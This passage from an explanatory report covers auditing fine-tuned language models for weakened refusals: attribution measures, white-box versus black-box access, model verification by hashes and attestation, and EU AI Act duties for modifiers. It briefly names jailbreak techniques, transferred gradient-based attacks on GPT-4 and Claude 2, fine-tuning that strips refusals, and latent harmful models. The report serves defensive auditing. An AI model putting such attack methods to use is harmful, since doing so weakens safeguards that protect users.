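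Three kinds of jailbreak lowered this number: adding a string of odd characters, translating the request into a less common language, and filling the prompt with examples of harmful replies. In Llama 2 13B, the contribution was highest for harmful requests in English and lowest for those in Malayalam. It also tended to be lower when a jailbreak worked, with an AUROC of 0.87 for the same model, though only 0.66 for one of the others. Nuti and colleagues present the measure as a tool for analysis, not a jailbreak detector.

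Refusals come from fine-tuning, so a low fine-tuning contribution can be a bad sign, and a high one doesn't show that a vendor has damaged the model. The published results count the original developer's instruction and safety training as fine-tuning, so they don't isolate the effect of anything the vendor did later. A tester could measure only the later training by replacing the pretrained model in the formula with the reference model, but *TuCo* does not test this.

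Nuti and colleagues also changed the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening the fine-tuning part. Strengthening it by 25% raised Llama 2 13B's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Interventions like this are better evidence of cause than measurements alone, because everything else stays the same.

### The argument for fuller access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because testers have to guess which inputs matter. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful reply more likely. Some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this calculation on open models and reusing the resulting prompts. A black-box tester with an open reference model can use the same method.

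Internal access can also provide evidence that a behaviour is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users according to their politics. If nobody can tell from its activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to adapt its answers to the user's politics. The reverse doesn't follow, because DarkIdol shows that a model can represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests without acting on it.

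An auditor with the weights could also train a copy of the model on harmless data and test it again. This could reveal a model like those in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, which behave safely until further training makes them harmful. It might still miss a model that needs different training to become harmful.

Training records can show who trained the model, when and on what data, and saved copies of the model from each stage let an auditor find when refusals fell. An auditor can also use the records to decide what to test, which is why the auditing agents that could read the training data did so much better than those that could only ask questions. But someone reading 5,000 polite booking messages would have little reason to expect that training on them would make the model refuse less. The tester still has to measure the effect of any possible cause the records identify, and the records may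 be incomplete or false.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives reasons to keep black-box testing even when more access is available. Black-box tests don't depend on how a system works inside, so the same test can compare services built in different ways, whereas Messenger's comparison with a clean copy works only within a model family. Black-box testing also creates fewer security risks than greater access does.

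Developers have their own reasons to prefer it. Google, while lobbying on a draft of the AI Act in 2021, claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. They do accept that leaked weights could expose trade secrets and enable misuse, and they describe several precautions:

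- An interface can run the auditor's analysis on the developer's servers without letting anyone copy the weights. The auditor can write and check the analysis on a mock model beforehand.
- Auditors can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at the sites they visit.
- Contracts and professional rules can punish leaks and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

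Each of these arrangements takes work. An auditor could reconstruct the weights from some kinds of internal measurement, so the developer has to review what the interface returns, and on-site auditing takes up staff time. For small models, at least, the arrangements would take far more effort than the scan itself, which runs in less than a minute.

### A supplied reference copy

A vendor can help a tester a great deal without revealing any weights. It can run the original model behind the same website, with the same filters, and let the tester switch between the old and new system prompts. Suppose this gives the following refusal rates for the hospital chatbot (the numbers are invented):

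| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Original weights** | 80% | 60% |
| **Fine-tuned weights** | 79% | 58% |

Changing the prompt lowers refusals by 20 or 21 percentage points, while changing the weights lowers them by only one or two. The tester can therefore attribute nearly all of the fall to the prompt, using only the model's replies. The tester needs all four combinations of prompt and weights because a prompt and a fine-tune might have little effect separately but a large one together.

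The tester has to trust that the vendor served the versions it described. Supervised access reduces this problem because an auditor who loads the model, or watches staff load it, doesn't have to rely on a label in a menu.

### Proving which model a service runs

An audit is useful to customers only if they get the model that the auditor examined. The simplest check uses a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. If any part of the file changes, so does the hash. The auditor can sign the hash of the approved weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can check it against that hash. But Messenger notes that the hash also fails to match when someone legitimately compresses the model or converts it to another format. Customers who see only the model's replies can't use this check because they don't have the file.

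Some processors can provide better evidence by recording which software they have loaded and signing the record with a key built into the chip. An outsider can then compare the record with the approved version. The record has to cover everything that affects the replies, including the adapter, the system prompt and the filters. Otherwise a vendor could load the approved weights and add an unapproved adapter. The outsider also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and needs some assurance that the replies came from that machine.

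Xu and Sheng propose using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The owner would publish a shortened fingerprint with a proof that it came from the model's weights. They also suggest that a trusted third party could hold the fingerprints and compare them in a dispute. They have built neither system, and they expect proofs for large models to be difficult to engineer. The proof would also have to be tied to the live service, because a vendor could otherwise prove the fingerprint of one model and answer customers with another.

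These methods can prove only which model is running. A signed model can still have damaged refusals, so somebody has to test its behaviour first.

### When a modified model must be disclosed in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model and publish a summary of its training content. The Act doesn't say when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The European Commission (2025) says in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication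 of such a change.

An ordinary fine-tune comes nowhere near this threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so for the same model it is enough to compare the amounts of text. Suppose a vendor trains on 5,000 booking conversations of 200 tokens each, three times over, and the original developer used 15 trillion tokens:

$$\frac{5{,}000 \times 200 \times 3}{15 \times 10^{12}} = \frac{3 \times 10^{6}}{15 \times 10^{12}} = \frac{1}{5{,}000{,}000}$$

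For a model with 8 billion weights, the booking run takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. The vendor would need about 1.7 million times as much training to reach one third of the compute used to train the original model. If the vendor can't find out or estimate that original figure, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The booking run is more than 200,000 times too small to reach even the lower threshold. Fine-tuning on the ten harmful examples that removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals would fall even further below it.

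The compute test is only indicative, so a regulator could reasonably argue under the general rule that a small fine-tune significantly changes systemic risk if it removes a very capable model's refusals. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. Applying the rule to a small open model would be harder still, because the model probably poses no systemic risk and its capabilities may be unchanged. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission says that few modifications may currently qualify and that its approach could change.

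Different rules apply when the original provider does the fine-tuning. The Commission treats any later training by the provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider must keep its documentation up to date however small the change. When a customer fine-tunes through a provider's interface, who counts as having modified the model may depend on who controls the weights. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that another Commission FAQ also links responsibility to operational control over the resulting system.

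Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after enforcement began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

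Even a modifier who qualifies as a provider must document only the changes and the new training data. Most of this documentation goes to regulators and to companies building on the model, not to the public. Many providers of free, open models are exempt from the technical documentation unless the model has systemic risk. The hospital's vendor may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system, but the rules for general-purpose models would probably not require it to publish anything about the discharge letters or the effect on refusals. A hospital that wants the training records, a reference copy or notice of later updates should therefore ask for them in its contract.
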